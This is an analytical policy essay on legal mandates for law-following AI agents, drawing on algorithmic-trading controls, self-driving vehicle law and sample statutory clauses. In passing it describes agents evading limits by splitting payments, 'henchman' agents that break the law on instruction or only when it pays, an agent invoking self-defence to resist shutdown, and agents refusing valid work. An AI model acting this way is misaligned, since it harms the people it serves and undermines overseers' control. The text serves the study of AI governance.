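The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. But some firms had left parts of the regulation out of their self-assessments, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who ran them. Some firms simulated too few market conditions. Some also tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and gave more thought to misconduct when they monitored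 trades afterward. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator demanded formal attestations of progress from two firms. Ten firms are a small sample, but it is plausible that firms are better at limiting orders than at testing for misconduct.

ESMA and national regulators checked firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA similarly concluded that most firms had integrated the controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. Its non-binding 2026 guidance addresses weaknesses like those at Knight and Citigroup. Under the guidance, firms should add up the small orders that an algorithm sends, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot exceed the original order, and a limit that a trader can override does not count as a hard block.

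The EU's trading rules do not mention AI, so ESMA applies the existing rules to AI-based trading. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA says a firm should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

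In the United States, the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, still covers the Market Access Rule and has a new section on generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting the systems they can reach. Measures like these confine an agent and record what it does, but they do not require evidence that it is disposed to obey the law.

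### Controls around the algorithm and the algorithm's own conduct

Most of these rules require controls around the algorithm and hold the firm responsible for the result. A price collar, for example, allows any order within the permitted range, whether it comes from a legitimate program or a spoofing program.

Article 5(4) of the EU regulation comes closest to a law-following requirement, because the firm must ensure that the algorithm itself complies with the regulation and with the rules of the exchanges. The clause does not name the Market Abuse Regulation, but it may cover manipulation indirectly, since exchange rules usually ban it too. The EU regulation deals with manipulation mainly by having firms look for it after the orders have gone out.

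Like a law-following agent, a hard block can reject an instruction from the firm's own trader. But the firm chooses its threshold according to how much risk it wants to take, whereas the law sets the limit for a law-following agent.

Firms also have a financial reason to block mistaken orders. Knight's loss was almost 40 times its fine. Profitable lawbreaking is harder to control this way. The chocolate maker in the hazelnut example would want to cap its purchasing agent's spending to protect its own money. But the cap would not catch a price agreement with a rival, because the agreement makes the hazelnuts cheaper, and the company would have little reason to maintain a control that did catch it.

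### What would carry over to AI agents

Several parts of the trading rules would suit general AI agents with few changes. A company could remain responsible for an agent even if it bought the software from someone else. It could release the agent in stages, with low limits at first, and test it again after each significant change. It could put hard limits on anything it can count, such as payments, messages, and the accounts an agent may open. Knight's case suggests checking those limits immediately before an action takes effect. A shutdown function would also be useful, provided the company could trace each action to a particular agent. Tracing would require an agent ID, a record or credential that links an agent to its developer and deployer.

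Part of the broker's role could carry over to AI agents. A bank could check an agent's payments without inspecting the agent, much as a broker checks a customer's orders. But every order to an exchange has to go through a firm with market access, while no single gatekeeper sees all the payments, emails, code, and instructions to people that a general agent can produce.

Legislators would find it harder to copy the limits themselves. Trading rules are a narrow body of law, and regulators can express much of what they want to prevent as a price, a quantity or a rate. The warden's forged note would pass any such limit because it is one short message. To stop it, a program would have to interpret the note and detect that it is false.

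AI agents would also be harder to test. Trading firms can replay data from past market crashes to see how a new algorithm performs, but nobody has a comparable record of everything that can happen in a prison or a negotiation. A firm can also cancel an order that is still waiting on an exchange, while an agent's employer cannot recall a threat or a leaked secret once someone has read it.

A capable agent might also work around a fixed limit. ESMA already warns that traders should not be able to get a blocked order through by splitting it into smaller ones. An AI agent told to complete a purchase might split the payment in the same way without anyone suggesting it, and a control that checked each payment separately would let the smaller payments through.

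## How does the law require automated vehicles to obey traffic rules?

Of all existing law, vehicle law comes closest to requiring AI agents to follow the law. Several legislatures require an automated vehicle to obey, on its own, traffic rules written for human drivers, whereas trading rules mostly place external limits on an algorithm. The vehicle must stop at red lights, notice temporary speed limits and respond to a police officer's hand signals, and there may be nobody inside who could lose a licence if it fails.

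An automated vehicle here means one that drives itself for at least part of a journey without anyone watching the road. A car with driver assistance can also steer and brake by itself, but the law requires the person behind the wheel to supervise it and holds that person responsible for its violations.

### Britain's "acceptably low risk"

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* after a four-year review by the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptable standard of safety, and "legally" as travelling "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

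Under the Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. This let Parliament apply existing traffic law to machines without rewriting it. Some offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, so the Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind. Running a red light is still an infraction, because that offence requires no intent, but conduct that is an offence only when intended is not. This approach suits traffic law better than it would suit the law of fraud, which requires intent and which a general AI agent might also break.

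The Act does not set a figure for an acceptably low risk. The Secretary of State judges the risk for particular places and conditions, so a car might meet the standard on motorways in daylight but not in city centres. A standard of zero risk would keep every automated vehicle off the road, since no developer could prove that its software will never misread a sign.

The Act is stricter once a vehicle is in use. After a single infraction, the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the agreement of the company responsible for the vehicle. Every authorised vehicle must have such a company, called an "authorised self-driving entity", which must be of good repute, financially sound, and responsible for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the test. After an infraction, the Secretary of State can also order this company to prevent similar ones, to make amends to other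 road users (even for "annoyance"), or to pay a penalty. A vehicle that needs nobody on board must also have a licensed operator. If an infraction was caused wholly by the operator's own failures, the self-driving entity is not subject to these orders or penalties.

The person in the driver's seat is not liable for how the vehicle drives itself. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), that person must still arrange insurance, pay tolls, and make sure children wear seat belts. They lose their immunity if the vehicle signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed.

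People can still go to prison for misleading the regulator, which relies heavily on what companies tell it. Withholding or falsifying safety information carries up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone.

None of this has been tested in practice yet, because the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the government was still consulting on a draft in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out the draft's ten principles. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, which contains advice as well as legal rules. Two British agencies have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a list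 of behaviours to look for in automated vehicles.

The Act also lets the government require traffic authorities to publish speed limits, road closures and bus-lane hours in a common digital format, so that a vehicle does not have to rely on signs alone.

### Germany's human supervisor

According to a Library of Congress (2021) summary, Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act requires a vehicle's equipment to be able to comply with traffic rules independently. The requirement has no allowance for an acceptable risk of violations. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal risk state", which means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on.

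Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area where it may drive. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, adds that a "technical supervisor" must monitor the vehicle and deactivate it if it gets into difficulty. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, this supervisor is a human responsible for ensuring compliance with traffic law. The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage even when not at fault, as with an ordinary car.

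A stopped vehicle can suggest a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This arrangement resembles the "Counselor" that O'Keefe proposed in 2022 for AI systems unsure of the law. It works while such stops are rare, but a supervisor with a hundred stranded vehicles would have little time to think about each.

### One approval for many traffic codes

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires automated lane keeping systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country they are in whenever they are active. These systems drive a car on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. A national authority tests the system and reviews the manufacturer's safety documents. Many other countries then recognise its approval under agreements administered by the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The authority can withdraw the approval if later vehicles do not match the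 approved type. National law determines who pays for a speeding offence.

Mutual recognition works well for headlamps, which can be the same everywhere, but traffic rules differ between countries. In Germany, for example, drivers in slow motorway traffic must leave a corridor open for emergency vehicles, and an approval authority in another country may never have tested for that. A proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, would require manufacturers to explain how they identify each country's rules and test for them. It would also give authorities in the other countries 30 days to comment on how to interpret the regulation.

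The UN rules on driver assistance are more modest. According to the text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, full compliance may not be possible for some manoeuvres because national rules are so complex and varied. The driver's continued involvement is supposed to make up for this. An automated vehicle has no such backup, and neither would an AI agent working unsupervised in several countries.

A newer UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. It would require them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities would also examine how the manufacturer manages safety and reports on its vehicles in use. The Department for Transport said in June that the regulation would probably take effect in early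 2027 if adopted.

### California's permits and police notices

The United States does not take part in this UN approval system. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate driverless cars. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. Its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted on April 28. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

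The California DMV regulation *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when a departure is "necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. The manufacturer must also promise to update the software by the date any change in traffic law takes effect. If customers own the cars, the manufacturer may not let the cars drive themselves until the updates are installed.

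California thus relies more than Britain does on the company's own assurances, although the DMV must approve the application and may consult outside experts on the safety case. Design is also easier to certify than results, because a manufacturer can honestly certify that it designed a car to stop for school buses even if the car sometimes fails to.

Until this year, a police officer in California who saw a driverless car break the law had no driver to cite. Since July 1, 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has let officers issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Officers can leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative or send it to the company.

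California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) then requires the company to pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed that the driving put others at risk. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The memo sets no fine for the violation itself. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that it will investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV says it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. Losing access to a city would harm a large company far more than a traffic fine would.

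### Stop signs, school buses and roadworks

Tesla designed software to break a traffic rule. From October 2020, test versions of its "Full Self-Driving" software, a driver-assistance system despite the name, let cars roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the speed limit on every approaching road was 30 mph or below. Many human drivers also roll through stops. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla told NHTSA it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

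The case shows that developers might program a machine to break a law when they think the violation is harmless and customers find strict obedience annoying. It also shows that federal recall law is limited to defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA could not rely on the rolling stop being illegal and had to treat it as dangerous.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, with some exceptions for divided roads. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that cars run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had illegally passed its buses. Several of these violations happened after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. That December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. Further violations followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation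 Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry.

Waymo's cars passed school buses apparently because their software failed to recognise what the law required in certain situations, or failed to act on it in time. Nothing suggests that Waymo intended this. A developer can quickly remove a deliberate violation, as Tesla more or less did, but a mistake of perception or judgment may persist after several attempts to correct it. The AI agents that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind could fail in both ways, and a promise to obey the law protects only against deliberate violations.

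On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways starting November 11, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The department said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

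The ban covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The halt in California was the company's second there in 2026, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

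The April regulations had given the DMV power to impose targeted limits of this kind, on location, speed, weather or fleet size. Such limits make enforcement more credible, because a regulator that can only ban a service outright will hesitate to do so when thousands of people rely on it. The DMV acted within six days of the Route 101 incident, though only after earlier incursions and attempts to correct them.

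### When a rule and safety conflict

Suppose a delivery van has broken down in a narrow street where a solid line forbids crossing into the oncoming lane. A human driver waits for a gap and goes around the van. An automated vehicle that never crossed a solid line would stay behind the van until someone towed it, and the cars behind would have to wait too or pass both vehicles.

Some apparent conflicts between law and common sense arise only because a programmer has copied a rule without its exceptions. For example, the British Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so an automated vehicle that did this would not be breaking the law.

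Where the law has no exception, the jurisdictions differ. The German vehicle must stop and refer the decision to its supervisor. California's safety exception leaves the decision to the manufacturer, whose engineers must specify in advance when the car may depart from the rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records a similar, earlier exception for the human test drivers of autonomous vehicles. Britain's definition of an infraction has no general safety exception, but the Secretary of State can decide not to penalize a sensible violation.

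The German approach is slow, but a named person takes responsibility for the exception. The British approach leaves a company unsure which violations the government will forgive. California's allows the fastest decisions on the road but is the easiest to apply too broadly, because a developer can describe many convenient violations as safety measures. For instance, it might argue that a full stop at an empty junction risks a rear-end collision.

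California's rules for driverless heavy trucks are stricter about detours. If police or roadworks divert a truck onto a road where it would exceed the legal height, length or weight, the manufacturer must make sure it can park legally while someone assesses whether the detour is lawful and physically possible. The truck may take an alternative route only if safety requires it to keep moving, and never for a commercial reason. Legislators could draw the same distinction for AI agents, whose principals will often want exceptions for commercial reasons.

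Stopping is not always safe. A stationary car can block an ambulance, and a car that stops in a fast lane to avoid a crash may cause one. California therefore requires companies to report vehicles that become immobilised. Emergency officials can also electronically declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. An AI agent that refuses to act can cause similar harm.

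### Why few crashes do not prove compliance

Waymo has a strong safety record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, from November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation cites an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The figures come from Waymo or rely on its data, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

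The same company's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed roads. These violations are consistent with a good safety record because most traffic violations do not end in a crash. For example, a car could repeatedly roll through empty junctions without hitting anyone. An average over hundreds of millions of miles also hides poor performance in rare situations, such as encounters with school buses. Britain's separate definitions of "safely" and "legally" reflect this difference between avoiding crashes and obeying traffic rules.

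To measure compliance, a regulator would have to compare the number of violations with the number of chances to commit one. The 19 incidents in Austin would be a failure rate of 2% if Waymo's cars had met about a thousand stopped buses, which would be alarming. If they had met a hundred thousand, the rate would be 0.02%, which might be better than many human drivers achieve.

Such data are hard to collect. California's notices cover only violations that a police officer saw. The British government will have wider powers. It will be able to require a company to provide information about whether, how and why a vehicle committed an infraction, and the vehicle's own recordings could reveal violations that no officer saw. The government will also be able to require police forces and local authorities to report incidents.

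The Department for Transport considered a numerical safety target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft principles. Early fleets in Britain will be too small to give statistically meaningful results, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. The draft relies instead on behaviour that officials can test beforehand in simulation, on a track and in traffic. Authorities in the Netherlands are considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems, using the driving skill required of trainee examiners as the benchmark. These tests can show whether a vehicle stops for a school bus in the situations the examiners thought to include.

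## How would a mandate define the laws an agent must follow?

Britain could define a driverless car's duties by pointing to existing traffic law, which is small enough for learner drivers to master in a few months. Almost any law could apply to what a general AI agent does, so a legislature would have to choose which ones to include. It would also have to decide which agents to cover, who is responsible for them, and how to treat offences that depend on a state of mind. The Fordham article offers some sample wording but leaves most of these choices to later research.

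### Which agents, and who bears the duty

O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, just as well. They admit that this definition is almost certainly too demanding for a statute, because an agent that could do most of those tasks would raise much the same problems. A loose definition would cover too much, since many existing programs behave a little like agents.

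A legislature could instead base coverage on the developer's size. An early draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue is easy to check, but this threshold would miss a small firm that adapts a freely available model for criminal customers. For a mandate that starts with government, basing coverage on use would be simpler. The law could cover any AI system that acts in a prison or a tax office without a person approving each step, whoever built it.

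The Fordham article suggests four possible duties, one for each stage of an agent's life cycle. Developers would have to take reasonable care to make an agent law-following. Knowingly possessing an agent that is not law-following would be a violation, with exceptions the article does not specify. Anyone who deployed such an agent (roughly, made it available to others) would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Users would be liable only if they knew the agent was not law-following.

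O'Keefe and colleagues argue that advance requirements suit developers better than ordinary users because developers are few and can more easily bear the cost. But a customer can undo some of a developer's work by retraining the agent or changing its instructions. If the chocolate maker bought a law-following agent and trained it to ignore competition law, the chocolate maker should be responsible for the hazelnut cartel. A statute would therefore also need to prohibit weakening an agent's restraints.

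All four duties fall on people and companies. Lawfare's record of the Cambridge workshop describes two objections to the further proposal to make the agent itself a "legal actor". Some participants feared that it would draw attention away from developers. Others thought a fair hearing on whether an agent had broken a duty might require giving the agent rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A mandate could follow that tradition by requiring a named person or company to answer for every agent it covers.

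### Which laws count

A mandate to follow all laws would be easy to draft but difficult in practice, because it would cover parking rules, obsolete ordinances and many laws that nobody enforces. Even O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for this.

Criminal law alone is a clearer category, but what it covers is partly accidental. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, while the European Commission punishes cartels with fines that EU law expressly classifies as non-criminal. An agent bound only by criminal law might refuse the hazelnut deal in Chicago and accept it in Brussels. Officials can also violate constitutional rights in many ways that are not crimes.

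A legislature could also list serious offences. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI to respect law, points to California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Both refer to the risk of a model doing something that "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. These laws use the phrase to describe catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a forged note that harms one prisoner. But the wording is useful because it lets a legislature apply existing offences to software without deciding whether software can commit them.

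Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, describe the same approach more generally. An agent would obey the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not they legally apply to it. For example, it would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product.

The drafter still has to specify which human the agent is compared with. It has to be a person in the agent's role, because a nurse may give injections that a passer-by may not, and a tax inspector may read files closed to everyone else. Some legal defences available to humans are also unsuitable for agents. People may sometimes use force to save their own lives, but a drafter would not want an agent to rely on that rule to resist being switched off.

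It may also be unclear which country's law applies. The chocolate maker might be in Belgium, its agent's servers in Ireland, the developer in California and the growers in Turkey. Kolt and colleagues list all of these as possible grounds for choosing a country's law, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. An agent could look up local rules in a regularly updated database, but it would first need to know which country's rules to look up. A first mandate could avoid much of this difficulty by covering only the enacting country's law.

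### Helping the user, and exceptions

A mandate that covered only the agent's own acts would be easy to evade. The chocolate maker's manager could have the agent draft the price agreement and plan how to hide it, then send the agreement personally. But if the mandate covered every contribution to a crime, the agent would have to question its user about everything, whereas a shop assistant who sells rope does not have to ask what it is for.

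Criminal law generally punishes people who knowingly and deliberately help with an offence, and a mandate could use a similar standard. The agent would refuse if the conversation or the documents it was working with made the illegal purpose clear. It should not infer that purpose from who the user is. In an example from Lawfare, an agent learns in training that men commit more violent crime than women, so it refuses a man a request it would grant a woman. That refusal could breach discrimination law.

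Helping becomes harder to define when a company uses several agents. One might collect the rival's bids, another calculate a common price and a third write to the growers, without any of them seeing the whole plan. The drafter could treat agents working on the same task for the same principal as a single agent.

A mandate would need some exceptions. Researchers need to study agents that will break the law on instruction, and security testers need agents that will attack a computer system with its owner's permission. Police may need an agent that can pose as a criminal. A drafter could allow these uses under a licence that states the purpose and requires records of what the agent did.

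### When does an agent intend something?

Most crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, making a false written statement to obtain property is an offence only if the person making it knows it is false or is reckless about it. Suppose the chocolate maker's sales agent tells a shop in writing that the hazelnuts are organic when they are not. Whether this counts as a violation depends on what the agent "knew".

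O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to determine an agent's state of mind. A court could infer it from outward facts, as it does with people. For instance, a rule could say that an agent knows any information that someone enters into it during a task. Under that rule, if the agent was given the supplier's invoice and the invoice said the nuts were not organic, the agent would count as knowing this. A court could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This text is safer to use as evidence of guilt than of innocence, because it is unclear how faithfully it reflects what produced the action. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, might eventually provide better evidence. Until then, a court could weigh all these signs together, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes for corporations.

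The Fordham article also considers offences that need no proof of the agent's state of mind. An agent would commit such an offence if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. For example, the law could call a false statement made to obtain property "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human offence. Legislators could also write a separate criminal code for AI agents that omits some mental elements.

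Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that today's AI has no intentions in the human sense. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose, they would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care.

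Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law looks for a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how his words would be taken, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of prosecution. Software has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to it. They add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

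The approaches give different answers if the supplier's invoice wrongly said "organic". If the offence has no mental element, the agent broke the law because its statement was false. Under the reasonable-person test it did not, since a careful human salesperson would also have believed the invoice. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the companies behind the agent took reasonable care, perhaps by checking a sample of the supplier's claims. Their standard works well for deciding who should pay after something goes wrong. But a mandate also needs a rule that the agent can apply before it acts and that an examiner can use to mark a test, and the reasonable-person version from the Fordham article is better for those purposes.

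Objective standards also have a weakness. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* warns that developers may say they could not have foreseen a harm because the agent caused it in a new or obscure way, and argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. That argument is persuasive if the law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. A company that lets an agent negotiate with rivals can foresee collusion, even if it cannot foresee the messages the agent will send.

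*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a similar approach. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. Most participants at the Cambridge workshop favoured attributing to an AI system whatever mental state best explains its behaviour, although many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices already cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, as Lawfare notes.

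### Outcomes, design or performance

A statute could take three forms. It could forbid violations outright, require steps to prevent them, or set a maximum rate.

An outcome duty makes every violation a breach, however careful the company was. It encourages any precaution that works, including human checks and keeping the agent away from risky tasks, and nobody has to examine how the agent was built. But it treats a careful developer whose agent makes a freak error the same as one who built a henchman. It also favors companies whose agents refuse every doubtful task, and it does not cover a henchman that has not yet had a good opportunity to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, so they attach their model duties to making or using a henchman rather than to each violation.

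A design duty requires developers to take reasonable steps to make an agent disposed to obey the law. Ayres and Balkin's proposals on defamation suggest that these steps could include choosing training data carefully, adding filters, testing thoroughly, and updating the agent when new problems appear. This duty can apply before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that a company can take all the usual steps and still produce an agent that breaks the law. Usual practice may also be a low standard. Research cited in the workshop record found that jurors deciding whether someone was careless give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. A jury might well excuse a developer for skipping an effective test if every other developer skipped it too.

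A performance duty limits how often an agent breaks the law. Examples include Britain's "acceptably low risk" standard for self-driving cars and the minimum test score that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for government agents. Diamantis has proposed a version for negligence law, in which an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury at a higher rate than people and AI systems combined in the same activity. That standard would tighten automatically as AI systems improved.

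However, a limit on the rate of violations treats them all as equal unless the drafter weights them. Suppose an agent decides a million benefit claims a year and may break the law in one case out of 100,000. The limit allows ten violations a year, whether the agent misses ten deadlines or denies ten valid claims from an official's personal enemies. A henchman could also meet the limit by obeying the law in routine cases and breaking it only when doing so was useful. Even a regulator that overcame the separate difficulty of measuring the rate accurately would need another rule for the gravest violations.

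The best basis for a law-following mandate is a duty to design agents to follow the law, because the proposal concerns how agents are disposed to act. Test scores can then serve as evidence that the design worked. A single serious violation could trigger an investigation without automatically proving fault.

### A sample clause and three cases

The following clause is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

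The first version of an illustrative mandate reads: "A person who deploys an AI agent must take reasonable care to ensure that the agent refuses to do anything that would be unlawful if a human did it."

This works for the hazelnut cartel, since human buyers who exchanged the same messages would break competition law. Ayres and Balkin point out that contract law already judges agreement by what a reasonable person would take the parties to mean. The same test would suit these messages, so nobody would need to prove a meeting of minds between two programs. If the agents never communicated and each learned to keep its bids low, the clause would probably not apply, because competition law generally allows people to do the same. A legislature that wanted to stop this would have to change competition law.

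The clause works less well for a benefits agent. A state official under pressure to save money might tell the agent to reject one in five valid disability claims and blame missing documents. Benefits law mainly binds the agency, so a human clerk who obeyed might not personally break the law. The clause must therefore also cover acts that would be unlawful for the organisation using the agent. It should also allow for honest mistakes, because an agent cannot refuse to issue a denial that it has no way of knowing is wrongful.

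In the third case, which is trivial, the chocolate maker's agent checks prices on a supplier's website whose terms of use forbid automated visits. That may be a breach of contract, and "unlawful" is broad enough to include it, so the agent would have to leave even though the supplier has lost nothing. Worse, any company could make rules for every law-following agent by editing its terms of use, for instance to ban price comparisons. The clause should leave out mere breaches of contract but still cover an agent that breaks through a password barrier to copy customer records.

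> **Illustration (revised version)**
>
> (1) Anyone who deploys an AI agent for government work, or for a private use on the attached list, must take reasonable care to ensure that the agent is disposed to refuse any act that it has good reason to believe is a covered violation, and any request to knowingly help with one.
>
> (2) A covered violation is an act that, if the deployer or a human in the agent's role did it, would be an offence carrying a prison sentence, a breach of competition law, or a breach of the laws that govern a public body's work. A breach of contract alone is not a covered violation.
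>
> (3) Where a violation depends on knowledge or intent, the agent is treated as knowing the information it received for the task, and as intending the results that a reasonable person with that information would expect.
>
> (4) If the agent is in serious doubt, it must ask a named person other than the one who gave the instruction. The named person must record the answer.
>
> (5) Nobody may deploy the agent until it reaches the regulator's minimum score.

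The benefits agent would now have to refuse. It knows from the claimants' medical files that their claims are valid, and it can expect that rejecting the claims will deprive them of money they are legally owed. The price agreement is still covered if purchasing is on the list of private uses, but the visit to the supplier's website is not covered.

A determined official could still get around the clause by removing the medical evidence before the agent saw the files, which would leave the agent with no good reason to refuse. Ordinary law would have to deal with that. The official could also demand a document that many disabled people struggle to obtain. This may be legal, and it is a matter for whoever writes the benefits rules.

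### Vagueness and overbreadth

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and they are strictest with criminal laws. The sample clause is open to this objection because "reasonable care" and many of the laws the agent must follow are flexible. A company could be punished for failing to train software to recognise a violation that lawyers would disagree about.

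One reply is that reasonable care has long been the ordinary standard in negligence, and businesses manage to operate under it. Kolt and colleagues add that law is better equipped to deal with ambiguity than the alternatives because it has precedents, established methods of reading statutes, and courts that settle disputes. A developer's instruction to "uphold fairness", by contrast, may come with only a few short examples. But the methods of interpretation can conflict. A judge who keeps to the words of a statute may reach a different result from one who looks to its purpose, so somebody would have to choose a method for the agent.

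O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. Federal judges already do something like this when they apply state law on a point that the state's highest court has not settled. The agent would have to ignore illegitimate influences on the result, such as a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. The method also works poorly for questions that courts rarely hear, including many about the powers of the executive branch.

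For these questions, the duty to ask in paragraph 4 is more useful. Agency law has a similar duty. As Kolt and colleagues note, agents must sometimes seek clarification from their principals. The legislature could also reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly use a henchman, and enforce the duty of care with fines or orders to fix the agent. That would greatly weaken the vagueness objection, because the harshest penalties would not depend on a disputed reading of the law.

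A different complaint is overbreadth, meaning that a rule covers conduct it should leave alone. An agent might refuse to help a novelist plot a fictional murder or a defence lawyer study a client's confession. The clause does not require either refusal, because neither activity is illegal. But it penalises too little caution and not too much, so a nervous company might set its agent to refuse anything that mentions crime. The regulator could correct this by also counting wrongful refusals in the test score, since an agent in a benefits office that will not process a valid claim does the same damage as one that rejects it.

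Narrowing the list of laws also reduces overbreadth, but it invites an objection that a reader made to *Law-Following AI 1* in 2022. The reader argued that few laws are worth having an AI system follow in all circumstances, and that a system acting on human preferences would follow those anyway. The benefits case suggests otherwise, because almost anyone would put the laws that protect claimants on a short list, yet the official giving the orders would prefer the agent to break them.

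### The federal proposals of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills in the US Congress that would impose duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The duties the article describes concern safety and oversight, and none is a general duty to make agents obey the law.

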